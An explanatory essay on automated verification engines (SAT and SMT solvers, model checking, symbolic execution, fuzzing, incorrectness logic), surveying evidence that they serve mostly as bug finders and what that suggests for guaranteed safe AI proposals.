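# Verification Engines as Bug Finders, and What They Suggest for Guaranteed Safe AI

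## The engines and the two answers they can give

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses logic to establish whether a program or circuit does what its designers intended. It reasons about all possible inputs at once, whereas testing runs the system on some of them and checks the results. Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare introduced program verification in the late 1960s, with methods for attaching logical assertions to a program and proving that they hold. People wrote these proofs by hand, which worked poorly for long programs. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist E. Allen Emerson recalled 15-page papers that proved half a page of program correct. Much of the later work in the field went into automating the proofs.

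A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A *counterexample* is a concrete input or run on which the system violates its specification. A *proof* is a machine-checkable argument that no counterexample exists within the stated model and assumptions.

### A small example

Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar built SAGE, a bug-finding tool, at Microsoft. Their 2012 article about it in ACM Queue uses the example of a function that receives a whole number x, computes y = x + 3, and aborts if y = 13. Here, the specification is that the function never aborts. Exactly one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values of a 32-bit x triggers the abort, so a tester who picks x at random has one chance in 2^32 of seeing it on any try.

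A solver goes about it differently. The engineer writes down what the function does, adds the *opposite* of the specification, and asks whether any values make the whole thing true:

y = x + 3 and y = 13

The solver returns x = 10, y = 13. That is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the function on 10.

Suppose a programmer inserts a line at the top that makes the function return early whenever x is greater than 9. The formula gains the condition x ≤ 9, and no values satisfy it any more. The solver answers "unsatisfiable", and this answer is a proof. *A History of Satisfiability* (Franco, Martin and Zhang, 2009) gives the general reason, which is that an argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the negation of its conclusion. Here the premises are the new line and the addition, and the conclusion is that y never equals 13 at the test.

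So one query to one engine yields either a failing input or a proof that, for that query, there is none. (In practice the engine may also run out of time or memory and give no verdict.)

### The engines

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. For "(a or b) and (not a)", it returns a = false, b = true. If "and (not b)" is added, no values make the formula true. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam worked on procedures of this kind in 1958 and published a famous one in 1960, as part of a method for proving theorems. Signals in a digital circuit are also true or false, so questions about hardware translate easily into this form.

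An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a SAT solver with added rules for integers, machine words, arrays and similar data. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the subject, works through a formula that requires a to be less than 3 and also either at least 3 or at least 5. The SAT part has no arithmetic, so it treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated variables and tries making the first false and the second true. The arithmetic part rejects this, since no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds that fact to the formula as a new constraint. The SAT part tries again and finds no solution. Such solvers have been used since the late 1970s. Much of their early use was in theorem provers, where they proved routine lemmas while a person worked on the main proof.

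Model checking applies to systems with a finite number of states, such as circuits and communication protocols. The checker searches the states for a violation of a specification about events over time, such as that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Edmund Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and J.P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented the method independently in the early 1980s. They wanted to verify systems without the drudgery of proofs. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes the 1981 paper's argument that proof construction is unnecessary for finite-state systems. Clarke and Emerson's early checker, EMC, could detect that some run violated a specification, but it didn't produce the run. In 1984 Michael Browne added counterexamples, which show the failing run, to a successor of EMC. In *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson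 and Sifakis (2009), Clarke remarks that "some people use model checking just for this feature."

A later variant, bounded model checking, limits the search to a fixed number of steps and gives the resulting formula to a SAT solver. A bounded search is sometimes enough to verify a property outright. When it isn't, the method is still good for finding bugs, as Clarke, Biere and colleagues explain in *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving*.

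Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of values. King's *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976) described EFFIGY, a system at IBM that did this. If the example function receives a symbol α in place of a number, y becomes α + 3. The test could then go either way, so execution splits into two branches. Each branch has a *path constraint*, the conjunction of input conditions under which the program follows that path. Here the constraints are α + 3 = 13 and α + 3 ≠ 13. King placed the technique between testing and proving, and said that in the simplest view it was an enhanced form of testing. *SELECT*, a system from 1975, was likewise intended as a compromise between an automatic prover and the ad hoc debugging of the day.

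Fuzzing began when Barton Miller and colleagues, inspired by noise on a communication line, sent random data to programs and watched for crashes. By 2000 Miller had co-authored a study that did the same to Windows NT applications. Most fuzzers now start from a valid file and alter it at random, and some keep the altered files that reach new code. This is *falsification*, a search for counterexamples that provides no guarantee if it finds none. A billion random runs of the x + 3 function without a failure would cover less than a quarter of its inputs.

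Whitebox fuzzing combines the last two methods. SAGE runs the example function on an ordinary input, say x = 0, and records the path constraint x + 3 ≠ 13. It then negates the constraint and passes it to an SMT solver, which returns x = 10. The starting value hardly matters. Molnar's *Whitebox Fuzzing* starts from 5 and gets the same constraint. Because the symbolic execution follows a concrete run, researchers also call this kind of engine "concolic", a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic".

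### What a proof would take

Nobody can prove that the abort in the original function is unreachable, because the input 10 reaches it. In the version with the early return, only one path leads to the abort, so a single "unsatisfiable" answer proves it unreachable. King pointed out that for any program with a finite tree of symbolic paths and an explicit specification, running every path symbolically is the same process as proving the program correct. In principle, whitebox fuzzing could also provide such a proof. The ACM Queue article concedes that in practice it doesn't, partly because real programs have a huge number of paths, and partly because pointers, floating-point arithmetic and calls to outside libraries make the constraints imprecise.

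Loops are the usual reason the number of paths becomes unmanageable. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then, for as long as data keeps arriving, calls the original x + 3 function and adds 4 to x. An engine can write out the first hundred rounds as one formula and prove that none of them aborts, but that proof doesn't cover round 101. King's remedy, which he took from Floyd, is an inductive predicate (programmers now usually call it an invariant), a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each round. Here the invariant can be "x is a multiple of 4". It is true of 0, it is true of x + 4 whenever it is true of x, and it rules out 10, the input that makes the function abort. The engineer has the solver search for a violation of each of these three claims. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" each time, which proves that no round can abort, however many there are. But a person or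 another program has to come up with the invariant first.

If the program adds 3 each time instead of 4, the same argument, that x never equals 10 because 10 isn't a multiple of 3, is valid for mathematical integers but fails on a 32-bit machine. There, a number that passes the top of the range wraps round to the bottom, and since 2^32 is not a multiple of 3, the numbers after the wrap are no longer multiples of 3. After 2,863,311,534 additions, x equals 10 and the program aborts. Adding 4 is safe because 2^32 is a multiple of 4. The definition of a proof includes the phrase "within the stated model and assumptions" because an argument that is valid for one kind of integer can fail for another.

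The gap between the two kinds of arithmetic causes real bugs. King's ideal version of the method assumed integers of unlimited size, and one of his demonstration programs, a binary search, finds the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* discusses a binary search that uses machine arithmetic. If both ends are 2^30, their sum is 2^31, which a 32-bit machine treats as a negative number, so the program looks for an array element that doesn't exist. A solver that applies the rules of machine arithmetic finds those values. Engineers at Microsoft combined such a solver, Z3, with an existing code analyser and found several overflow bugs in the company's software.

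Arithmetic is among the easier things to model correctly. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, Sifakis thought faithful models were relatively easy to extract for hardware and quite a bit harder for software. He said nobody knew how to build such models for a system that combines software with the hardware that runs it.

### Sound and complete

The words "sound" and "complete" confuse newcomers, partly because "sound" has different meanings in different fields. In logic, a sound system proves only valid arguments. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, notes that people who build bug detectors call a tool sound if it can detect every error of a certain class. In Communications of the ACM, software engineering professor Bertrand Meyer defines an analysis as sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors.

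Meyer's main point is that the words swap when the tool's job is reversed. Imagine an analyser that wrongly labels a piece of working code as unreachable. If its job is to warn programmers about bad style, it has raised a false alarm, and by Meyer's definition it is incomplete. If a compiler relies on the same analysis to delete unreachable code, the mistake breaks the program, and the analysis is unsound. The same reversal separates proving from bug finding:

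| | Judged as a prover ("this program is correct") | Judged as a bug finder ("this input makes it fail") |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never passes a faulty program | Never reports a failure that isn't real |
| Complete | Passes every correct program | Finds every failure |

A random fuzzer run on the x + 3 function is sound as a bug finder, because every crash it reports is real, but it is very incomplete. A crude checker that flags any function containing an abort is sound as a prover, but it also flags the repaired version, which has no bug. From here on, "sound" has the prover's meaning, and a *complete verifier* is one that, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a real counterexample.

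For most interesting properties of programs, no tool can be both sound and complete in every case. Meyer thinks tools should keep soundness, but he warns that false alarms make an analyser useless because programmers stop reading its output. Given these drawbacks, Xie and colleagues predict that unsound tools will come into wide use before sound ones in almost every area. They point to C and C++, popular languages of the 1980s with deliberately unsound type systems, and to Java, which followed in the mid-1990s with a type system intended to be sound. They expect sound tools to prevail where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Their short position paper offers a few historical examples and no figures on adoption, so it shows only that the prediction is plausible.

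### The claim under test

The historical claim is that researchers built these engines to prove systems correct, and that their largest use has been to produce inputs that make systems fail. The first half fits the solvers and the model checkers reasonably well, but not symbolic execution, which was a testing technique from the start. King himself judged testing "more exploitable" in the short term than verification. Fuzzing had no connection to proof until whitebox fuzzers began using the solvers.

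The second half depends on what "largest" measures. Machine time, number of queries, bugs found and failures prevented could each give a different ranking, and failures prevented are the hardest to count. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, report that SAGE had solved over 3.4 billion constraints since June 2010, and describe their deployment as the largest computational use of an SMT solver up to then. Its purpose was always to find bugs, but it also produced many small proofs as a by-product. In one sample run on a large Office application, 2,980 queries produced new test inputs and 22,978 came back "unsatisfiable". Each "unsatisfiable" answer, nearly nine in ten of the total, proved that no input could follow the recorded path up to some branch and then turn the other way, as far as SAGE's constraints were accurate.

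Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that pair an AI system with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. The proposals aim at proof, but if the older engines have been useful mainly for finding failures, the same could be true here. A world model or a safety specification might then be worth building to help search for dangerous behaviour, even if no proof is ever produced.

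The evidence on the historical claim comes from complexity theory, solver benchmarks, laboratory experiments, Microsoft's production logs, public contests, processor design records, audits of verified software and surveys of its users. The evidence on AI comes from experiments with neural network verifiers and simulators, and experts still disagree about whether proof is a realistic goal.

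## Theory: why a counterexample costs less than a proof

Computer scientists have several reasons to expect that finding a counterexample takes less work than finding a proof. Some concern the logic itself, while others concern the consequences of a mistake or how much of a program the engine has to examine.

### Short and long certificates

A certificate is evidence that lets someone check an answer without repeating the search. For "satisfiable", the certificate is a list of values, one per variable, which anyone can check quickly by substituting them into the formula. For "unsatisfiable", it is a refutation, a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a search method whose deductions can all be derived using one rule, *resolution*, which lets us conclude "b or c" from "a or b" and "(not a) or c".

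In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some short formulas have only very long resolution refutations. His example was the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each hole holds at most one pigeon. The usual formula claims that they do fit, and for eleven pigeons and ten holes it has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Haken showed that the length of its shortest refutation grows exponentially with the number of holes. With one pigeon fewer, the formula is satisfiable, and a list of which pigeon goes in which hole is a certificate.

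Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found an extreme case in 2016. They wanted to colour the whole numbers from 1 to N red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for N = 7,824, and the certificate, a colouring stored at one bit per number, takes up less than a kilobyte. It is impossible for N = 7,825, and the solver's proof took up about 200 terabytes.

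These worst cases don't show how hard certificates and refutations are to find in practice. Haken's result is about resolution, and a solver with a rule for counting can refute the pigeonhole formula easily. A short certificate can also be very hard to find. For example, an input that produces a given output of a cryptographic hash function is a short certificate, but the function is secure only if nobody can find one. Many refutations that come up in real programs, on the other hand, are easy. In the SAGE run on an Office application, nearly nine in ten answers were "unsatisfiable", so the solver could evidently refute that kind of formula easily.

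### Mistakes that cost one run

Suppose an engine is analysing the repaired x + 3 function, which returns early when x is greater than 9. The engine loses track of the condition x ≤ 9 and proposes x = 10 as a counterexample. When the tool runs the function on 10, the function returns normally, so the tool discards the proposal and the mistake wastes one run. Now suppose the engine is analysing the original function and overlooks the branch that aborts. A bug finder would miss the bug, while a prover would wrongly guarantee that the function never aborts.

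If an engine drops a constraint, its "unsatisfiable" answers remain trustworthy, because a formula that has no solution with fewer conditions has none with more. Its counterexamples may be false, though. If it skips a path or replaces an unknown with a guessed value, its counterexamples remain real, but its "unsatisfiable" answers are no longer reliable. A prover can therefore drop constraints and accept some false alarms, but it can't skip paths or guess values. A bug finder can do all three if it runs every candidate counterexample to check that it is real. Hybrid fuzzers, which combine random mutation with a concolic engine, drop constraints on purpose for this reason.

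All this assumes that one run can show whether a reported bug is real, which isn't true of concurrent programs. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) describes a stack (a last-in, first-out list) that two threads share. Each thread pushes an item and then pops one, so neither should find the stack empty. But the push function has a bug. If both threads read the empty stack before either writes to it, the second write erases the first, and one of the pops finds nothing. On an eight-core machine, this often took more than a thousand runs to show up. If a bug appears once in a thousand runs on average, there is still a 37% chance that a thousand runs will all be clean, so a developer who fails to reproduce a reported bug can't conclude that the report was false.

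False reports also take up developers' time. According to Moine and colleagues, language models now produce so many that some popular open-source projects, such as curl, have announced the end of their bug bounty programmes. They propose that a model should have to submit each report with a proof that shows step by step how the bug arises, and that a proof assistant should check it. In their tests on bugs they had planted, this cost less than a dollar per bug on average. The model also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in a library of concurrent data structures. So a counterexample sometimes needs its own proof, but that proof follows a single order of events, whereas a proof that the stack is correct has to cover every order.

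### Small instances

Daniel Jackson designed Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser turns questions about small instances into formulas for a SAT solver. His *small-scope hypothesis* is that most bugs show up in some small instance, such as a list with three elements or a protocol with two participants. If he is right, a tool that checks every small instance will find most bugs, and it can stop there. A proof has to cover instances of every size, which usually means that somebody has to find an invariant. (A finite-state system has a completeness threshold, a number of steps after which a bounded search amounts to a proof, but the threshold is often too large to reach.)

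The faulty stack fits the hypothesis well. Two threads with two operations each are enough to expose the bug, and a tool that tried every order of events would find it, however rarely it occurs in ordinary runs. Other bugs don't fit, such as an example in Bruni and Gori's course slides, *Program analysis* (2024), in which a loop keeps adding 1 to x and is followed by an error if x = 242. A search that stops after a hundred rounds of the loop would miss this error.

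The bug in the previous section's loop, which adds 3 each time, is even harder to find on a 32-bit machine, where the loop aborts only after almost three billion additions. But the scope can also limit the width of the integers. With 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15, the same loop aborts after 14 additions, so a search over small machines would find the bug quickly. Shrinking the integers doesn't help find the error at 242, because 242 doesn't fit into 4 bits. The hypothesis is an assumption about the mistakes programmers usually make, and it is a poor one for errors that depend on a large constant or a long counter.

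### Incorrectness logic

In 2020 Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, published *incorrectness logic*, which gives bug finding its own rules of proof. It mirrors Hoare's logic of correctness. Hoare's triple {P} c {Q} means that if the program c starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, its final state satisfies Q. O'Hearn's triple [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state that satisfies Q from some state that satisfies P. If post(c, P) is the set of final states that c can reach from P, then:

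- {P} c {Q} means post(c, P) ⊆ Q
- [P] c [Q] means Q ⊆ post(c, P)

Hoare's Q may include states that never occur, while O'Hearn's may omit some that do. Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023) describe Hoare logic as having no false negatives and incorrectness logic as having no false positives. O'Hearn also labels each result "ok" or "er", depending on whether the program ended normally or with an error.

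The original example function takes two lines:

1. y := x + 3
2. if y = 13 then error

Start with the presumption "true", which allows any x. After line 1, the reachable states are those in which y = x + 3. At line 2, follow only the branch in which y = 13. Together the two equations give x = 10, so the triple is:

[true] y := x + 3; if y = 13 then error [er: x = 10 and y = 13]

This proves that the bug is real without using the other branch. By contrast, a correctness proof that {x ≤ 9} guarantees {y ≤ 12} for the same two lines has to cover both branches and rule out the error.

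In exchange, the result of an incorrectness triple has to be precise. If the result were only [er: y = 13], the triple would be false, because it would include the state x = 0, y = 13, which the function can't reach. O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a talk on this work, explains that a bug finder must keep information along each path it follows but may drop some of the paths, while a prover may drop information but must keep all the paths.

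The logic also justifies guessing. If an engine has derived only that y is the square of some unknown z, it may replace that fact with y = 49, because the rules allow it to shrink the set of states in the result. O'Hearn links this step to tools such as SAGE that use concrete values when a constraint is too hard to solve. He also reports that Pulse, an analyser for C++, ran 2.75 times as fast when it tracked at most 20 cases at a time instead of 50, and still found 97% of the issues.

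But the logic doesn't show that bugs are easy to prove. O'Hearn's completeness theorem guarantees a derivation for every true triple, but it assumes an oracle that decides every implication between formulas, and much of the difficulty is in deciding those implications. A tool can also meet the guarantee against false positives by never reporting anything, because a triple whose result contains no states is always valid.

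### When random testing is cheaper

Even if counterexamples take less work to find than proofs, a solver may not be the most efficient way to find them. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares two testers. The paper divides a program's inputs into k groups, where the inputs in each group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. The random tester draws inputs uniformly and spends one unit of time on each. The ideal systematic tester tries one input from an untested group each time and spends c units of time on it. A tester has reached confidence x when the groups it has tried contain a fraction x of all inputs.

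After n units of time the systematic tester has tried n/c of the k groups. Its expected confidence is n/(ck), so it reaches x at time n = ckx. The random tester misses a group that holds a fraction p of the inputs with probability (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−pn). Let p_min be the share of the smallest group and let a = k·p_min, which is at most 1. Once n is large, the share of inputs that the random tester is still missing is at most about a·e^(−an/k). If the two testers reach x at the same moment, that share is 1 − x and n is ckx, which gives:

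1 − x ≤ a·e^(−acx), and therefore c ≤ ln(a/(1 − x)) / (ax)

To get a bound for every program, take the value of a that makes the right-hand side largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = e(1 − x). The logarithm is then 1, and what remains is:

c ≤ 1/(e·x·(1 − x))

Because a can't exceed 1, the bound applies only when x is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. At 90% confidence, the bound is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.09. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test may take at most 41 milliseconds. If it takes longer, random testing is expected to reach 90% confidence first, whatever the program.

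A systematic tester that stays under 41 milliseconds may still be the less efficient one. If all the groups are the same size, the testers break even at c = −ln(1 − x)/x, which allows the systematic tester only 26 milliseconds. A program reaches the 41-millisecond bound at 90% only if one group has about 73% of the inputs and a great many tiny groups of equal size share the rest.

| Confidence | Upper bound on c | Break-even when all groups are equal |
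|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 37 | 4.7 |
| 99.99% | 3,700 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | 370,000 | 14 |

Böhme and Paul simulated four distributions of group sizes, and at 99% confidence the real break-even point never exceeded 7. Practical tools should do worse than the ideal one, because they can only estimate where the groups are and their tests take longer as fewer easy targets remain.

The upper bound grows without limit as x approaches 1. The ideal systematic tester has tried every group after ck units of time and then has a proof, while the random tester can never be certain that it has tried them all. So the closer a customer wants to get to proof, the more time an analysis can take and still be worth using.

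Rare errors also favour analysis when the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. Böhme and Paul give the example of a program with a million paths, where only one input in a hundred million follows the rarest path. If the aim is to exercise as many paths as possible in an hour, and each random test takes 10 milliseconds, a symbolic execution tool can spend about a second on each test, a hundred times as long, and still match random testing.

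For the x + 3 function, the better testing method depends on the goal. The function's inputs fall into two groups, one of which contains only the number 10. A single random test almost certainly lands in the other group and raises confidence to more than 99.9999999% without finding the abort. But if the goal is to find the abort, a systematic test can take about two billion times as long as a random one before it becomes less efficient under the same model.

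Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching once the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. With equal groups and c = 5, the switch comes after random testing has found 80% of the groups.

### The price of the next bug

As random testing goes on, each new bug takes more computing to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on nearly three hundred open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because each doubling adds only about the same number of new bugs as the one before. The number of new bugs rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, with an R² of over 97%. This is probably because random inputs trigger some bugs far more often than others, so doubling the number of inputs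 reveals only the next-rarest few.

Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the time stamps of ordinary campaigns by two, four, eight and so on. This assumes that machines cooperate perfectly, so it understates how many machines are needed. The fits also cover a limited range, up to 256 times the original speed for the one-minute campaigns and up to eight times for the largest set of programs. The pattern cannot hold indefinitely, because no program has infinitely many bugs.

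They illustrate the law with a thought experiment. A company runs fuzzers on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses a hundred times as many machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need a hundred times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find up to five more. They estimate that an attacker with only twice as many machines as the company would have a 15% chance or less of finding even one. That looks low, since five bugs per hundredfold increase works out at about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

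If N independent random inputs all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in N inputs fail. After a billion clean runs, that means fewer than about three in a billion. Even so, a billion random runs of the x + 3 function would miss the abort 79% of the time. Coverage-guided fuzzers don't draw their inputs independently, so this bound doesn't directly apply to them. A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing is mainly evidence that the same fuzzer with the same setup would need a lot of computation to find the next bug. It is much weaker evidence about other methods, such as an SMT solver, which finds the aborting input x = 10 immediately.

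### An adversary who needs one flaw

For a program that faces only accidents, removing the most common failures removes most of the harm. But an attacker can search for rare inputs that cause failures, and needs only one. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of them in a year, independently of the others. The attacker is then practically certain to find at least one. If the defenders fix 500 flaws, the chance is still above 99%. If they fix 900, it is 63%. An outsider who knew that the defenders had fixed 900 flaws, but not how many there were originally, couldn't tell how safe the program was.

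This calculation treats every flaw as equally hard to find, which understates how much bug finding helps defenders. Defenders who fuzz their own software remove the flaws that fuzzing finds most easily, so attackers who use the same fuzzer have to start where the defenders stopped. By Böhme and Falk's law, each further flaw takes those attackers exponentially more computation to find. The defence is weaker against attackers who use a different method, which may find the remaining flaws easily.

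A proof that no input reaches the abort holds no matter how many machines the attacker has or what method they use, but only within the proof's model. For example, the proof for the loop that adds 3 assumed unlimited integers, so an attacker could still break the loop by sending data until the numbers wrap around.

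## Solver benchmarks and industrial trials: bounded model checking and modern SAT solvers

The first model checkers stored the states of a system one by one. Clarke and colleagues put the limit of these checkers at less than a million states, about as many as a circuit with twenty latches (one-bit memory cells) can have. Around 1990, several groups replaced the list of states with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which let model checkers handle some systems with 10^20 or more states.

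A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a truth table compressed into a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and stores identical parts of the table only once. The model checker starts with a BDD of the initial states, adds the states that are one step away, and repeats this until it reaches a bad state or finds no new states. If it finds no new states, it has proved that no bad state is reachable.

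How well the table compresses depends on the order of the variables. A diagram that checks whether two 32-bit registers hold the same number needs only about three nodes per bit if it tests the first bit of both registers, then the second bit of both, and so on, because it only has to track whether the pairs have matched so far. If it tests all of one register first, it needs a separate node for each of that register's 2^32 values. All known algorithms for finding a good order take exponential time, so engineers often supplied one by hand. For some functions, such as multiplication, no order compresses the table well.

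Clarke and colleagues checked a shift-and-add multiplier against a standard 16-bit multiplier, one output bit at a time. One version of the BDD-based checker SMV was still working on the eighth bit after 17 hours, and another needed more than a gigabyte of memory for the ninth. PROVER, a SAT-based tool, finished all sixteen bits in 18 minutes using at most 5 megabytes. This early success for SAT solvers was a proof that two circuits agree and did not involve finding a bug.

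### A violation within k steps

Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu published bounded model checking in 1999. The method never builds the set of reachable states. It writes out k steps of the system as one formula and adds the claim that something goes wrong along the way:

I(s₀) and T(s₀, s₁) and … and T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (not P(s₀) or … or not P(sₖ))

Here s₀ to sₖ are the states at each step, I is true of initial states, T is true of two states if the system can move from the first to the second, and P is the specification. Values that satisfy the formula describe a run that violates P. If there are none, the system can't violate P within k steps.

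Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a two-bit counter that starts at 0. Its low bit a flips at every step, and its high bit b flips whenever a was 1. Suppose the specification is that the two bits are never both 1. For k = 2, the formula contains these conditions:

- a₀ = 0 and b₀ = 0
- a₁ = not a₀ and b₁ = (a₀ xor b₀)
- a₂ = not a₁ and b₂ = (a₁ xor b₁)
- (a₀ and b₀) or (a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂)

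("Xor" means that exactly one of the two is 1.) The first three lines leave only one possibility, shown in the first three rows of this table:

| Step | a | b | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No row up to step 2 has two 1s, so the formula is unsatisfiable. For k = 3, the engineer adds another copy of the counting rule and appends "(a₃ and b₃)" to the last line. The formula is now satisfiable, and the four rows are the counterexample.

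This counter has no inputs, so it has only one run. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2^1000 possible input sequences over ten steps, and a single formula covers all of them. Engineers usually start with a small k and increase it, so the first counterexample they find is one of the shortest.

### How the solver searches

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) is a search by guessing in which every dead end produces a new clause. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is a set of literals joined by "or". Take a formula with four clauses, all of which must be true:

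1. (not a) or (not c) or d
2. (not c) or e
3. (not d) or (not e)
4. b or c

The solver starts with a *decision*, a guess that a is true. This forces nothing, so the solver guesses that b and then c are true. Now *unit propagation* begins. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true, so clause 1 forces d to be true and clause 2 forces e to be true. Both literals of clause 3 are then false, which is a *conflict*.

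A simple backtracking search would reverse the last guess and carry on. A CDCL solver first works out which guesses caused the conflict by applying the resolution rule backwards from clause 3. Resolving clauses 3 and 2 removes e and gives "(not c) or (not d)". Resolving the result with clause 1 removes d and gives the *learned clause*:

5. (not a) or (not c)

The guess about b had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver *backjumps*, undoing the guesses about c and b but keeping the one about a. Clause 5 now forces c to be false, clause 4 forces b to be true, and any values of d and e that aren't both true complete the solution. In a large formula there may be hundreds of irrelevant guesses between a and c, and without clause 5 the solver could reach the same conflict under many combinations of them.

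If a conflict arises with no guesses in effect, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the learned clauses make up the refutation. The solver collects pieces of a possible refutation while it searches for a solution, so it has no separate mode for proofs.

### GRASP and Chaff

The method of learning from conflicts comes from GRASP, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented in 1996. The solver traces a conflict back to its causes, records them as a clause and jumps back past irrelevant guesses (Marques Silva, 1996). Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag independently built similar techniques into their solver relsat.

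Chaff, published in 2001, made the same kind of search much faster. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues report that for most problems, a solver spends over 90% of its time on unit propagation. The obvious method is to count the false literals in each clause and update the count whenever another becomes false. For a clause with 100 literals, that can mean 99 updates before the clause forces anything. Chaff instead watches two non-false literals in each clause. As long as neither becomes false, the clause can't force anything, and the solver doesn't need to look at it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another literal to watch. The solver doesn't have to update the watched literals when it backtracks.

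The second change was in how the solver picks its next guess. Chaff keeps a score for every literal, raises it whenever a new clause contains that literal, and periodically divides all the scores by a constant. It picks the literal with the highest score. Since most new clauses come from conflicts, this keeps the search focused on the latest conflicts. Moskewicz and colleagues credit this rule with a tenfold improvement on their hardest problems.

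Chaff also restarts often, dropping all its guesses but keeping the learned clauses that are still relevant. It may restart thousands of times on one hard formula. Restarts probably mattered less than the other two changes, because GRASP had them too and Moskewicz and colleagues could often get similar results without them.

Moskewicz and colleagues tested Chaff against GRASP and another solver, SATO. On DIMACS, an older set of general benchmarks, the three were often comparable. The difference was much larger on formulas from microprocessor verification. Chaff solved one set of 48 in 48 seconds, while GRASP took 770 seconds and failed on five of them, with each run limited to 100 seconds. On a set of 100 satisfiable formulas, Chaff needed 457 seconds in total, while SATO failed on 32 of the first 41. Moskewicz and colleagues report a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude on difficult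 problems. They were measuring their own solver, but if anything the measured ratios are too low, because the other solvers failed on some formulas.

Unsatisfiable formulas were harder in these tests. Chaff averaged about 5 seconds on the satisfiable set just mentioned and 31 seconds on another satisfiable set of 100, compared with 184 seconds on a set of four unsatisfiable formulas. But the sets came from different designs, so the averages don't separate the effect of satisfiability from that of problem size.

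### The trial at Motorola

Clarke and colleagues also tried bounded model checking on a PowerPC processor that Motorola was designing. The designers had written assertions, which are conditions that should always hold, into their simulation model. The researchers took 20 assertions from five parts of the chip, each with between 209 and 371 latches. They first tested whether each assertion was true for every combination of signals, then tested whether it was an inductive invariant, and finally searched for a violation within 0 to 20 steps. Each SAT solver run had a 15-minute limit, and SMV had an hour per assertion.

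SMV finished one of the 20 assertions. The SAT solvers proved four and found counterexamples to twelve, all within two steps and in less than a second each. They left four undecided, having ruled out violations only within the first 4 to 10 steps.

The designers found that all twelve counterexamples were false alarms, so the trial uncovered no bugs, although the method is now best known for finding them. The researchers had let the inputs of each part take any values, including combinations that the rest of the processor would never send. The four proofs were still valid, because a property that holds for all inputs also holds for the ones the processor actually sends.

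This result shows that a counterexample is only as reliable as the model of the surroundings. It doesn't show that the method was bad at finding bugs, since there may not have been any in those assertions. Clarke and colleagues suggested writing down the constraints on each part's inputs, then checking them as assertions about the neighbouring parts that produce those inputs. They also thought that random simulation would probably have found the same violations quickly, and that SMV might have done better with accurate input constraints.

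### The trial at Intel

Intel's engineers suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to BDDs. The SAT-based tools had searched a limited number of steps while the BDD-based tools searched without limit, and researchers had tuned only the SAT-based tools. In *Benefits of Bounded Model Checking at an Industrial Setting* (2001), Copty, Fix and colleagues therefore adapted Forecast, Intel's BDD-based checker, to bounded search and compared it with Thunder, a new SAT-based checker.

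They chose 15 real test cases in which Forecast had already found a violation, and added two hard cases with no violation to find. Thunder always ran with its default settings. Forecast ran once with default settings and once with the best settings and variable order that an expert had found for each circuit. Some of the results, with a time limit of three hours, were:

| Circuit | Steps | Thunder, default | Forecast, default | Forecast, tuned |
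|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 1.9 s | 6,189 s | 1.0 s |
| 13 | 37 | 195 s | timed out | 1,586 s |
| 15 | 12 | 1,071 s | timed out | 17 s |
| 16 | 40 | timed out | timed out | 16 s |

On the 17 circuits, Forecast with default settings timed out seven times and Thunder three times. There was no clear winner between Thunder and the tuned version of Forecast. The tuned version's times exclude the expert's work on tuning, which nobody had recorded. Copty and colleagues conclude that Thunder's main benefit was making this work unnecessary.

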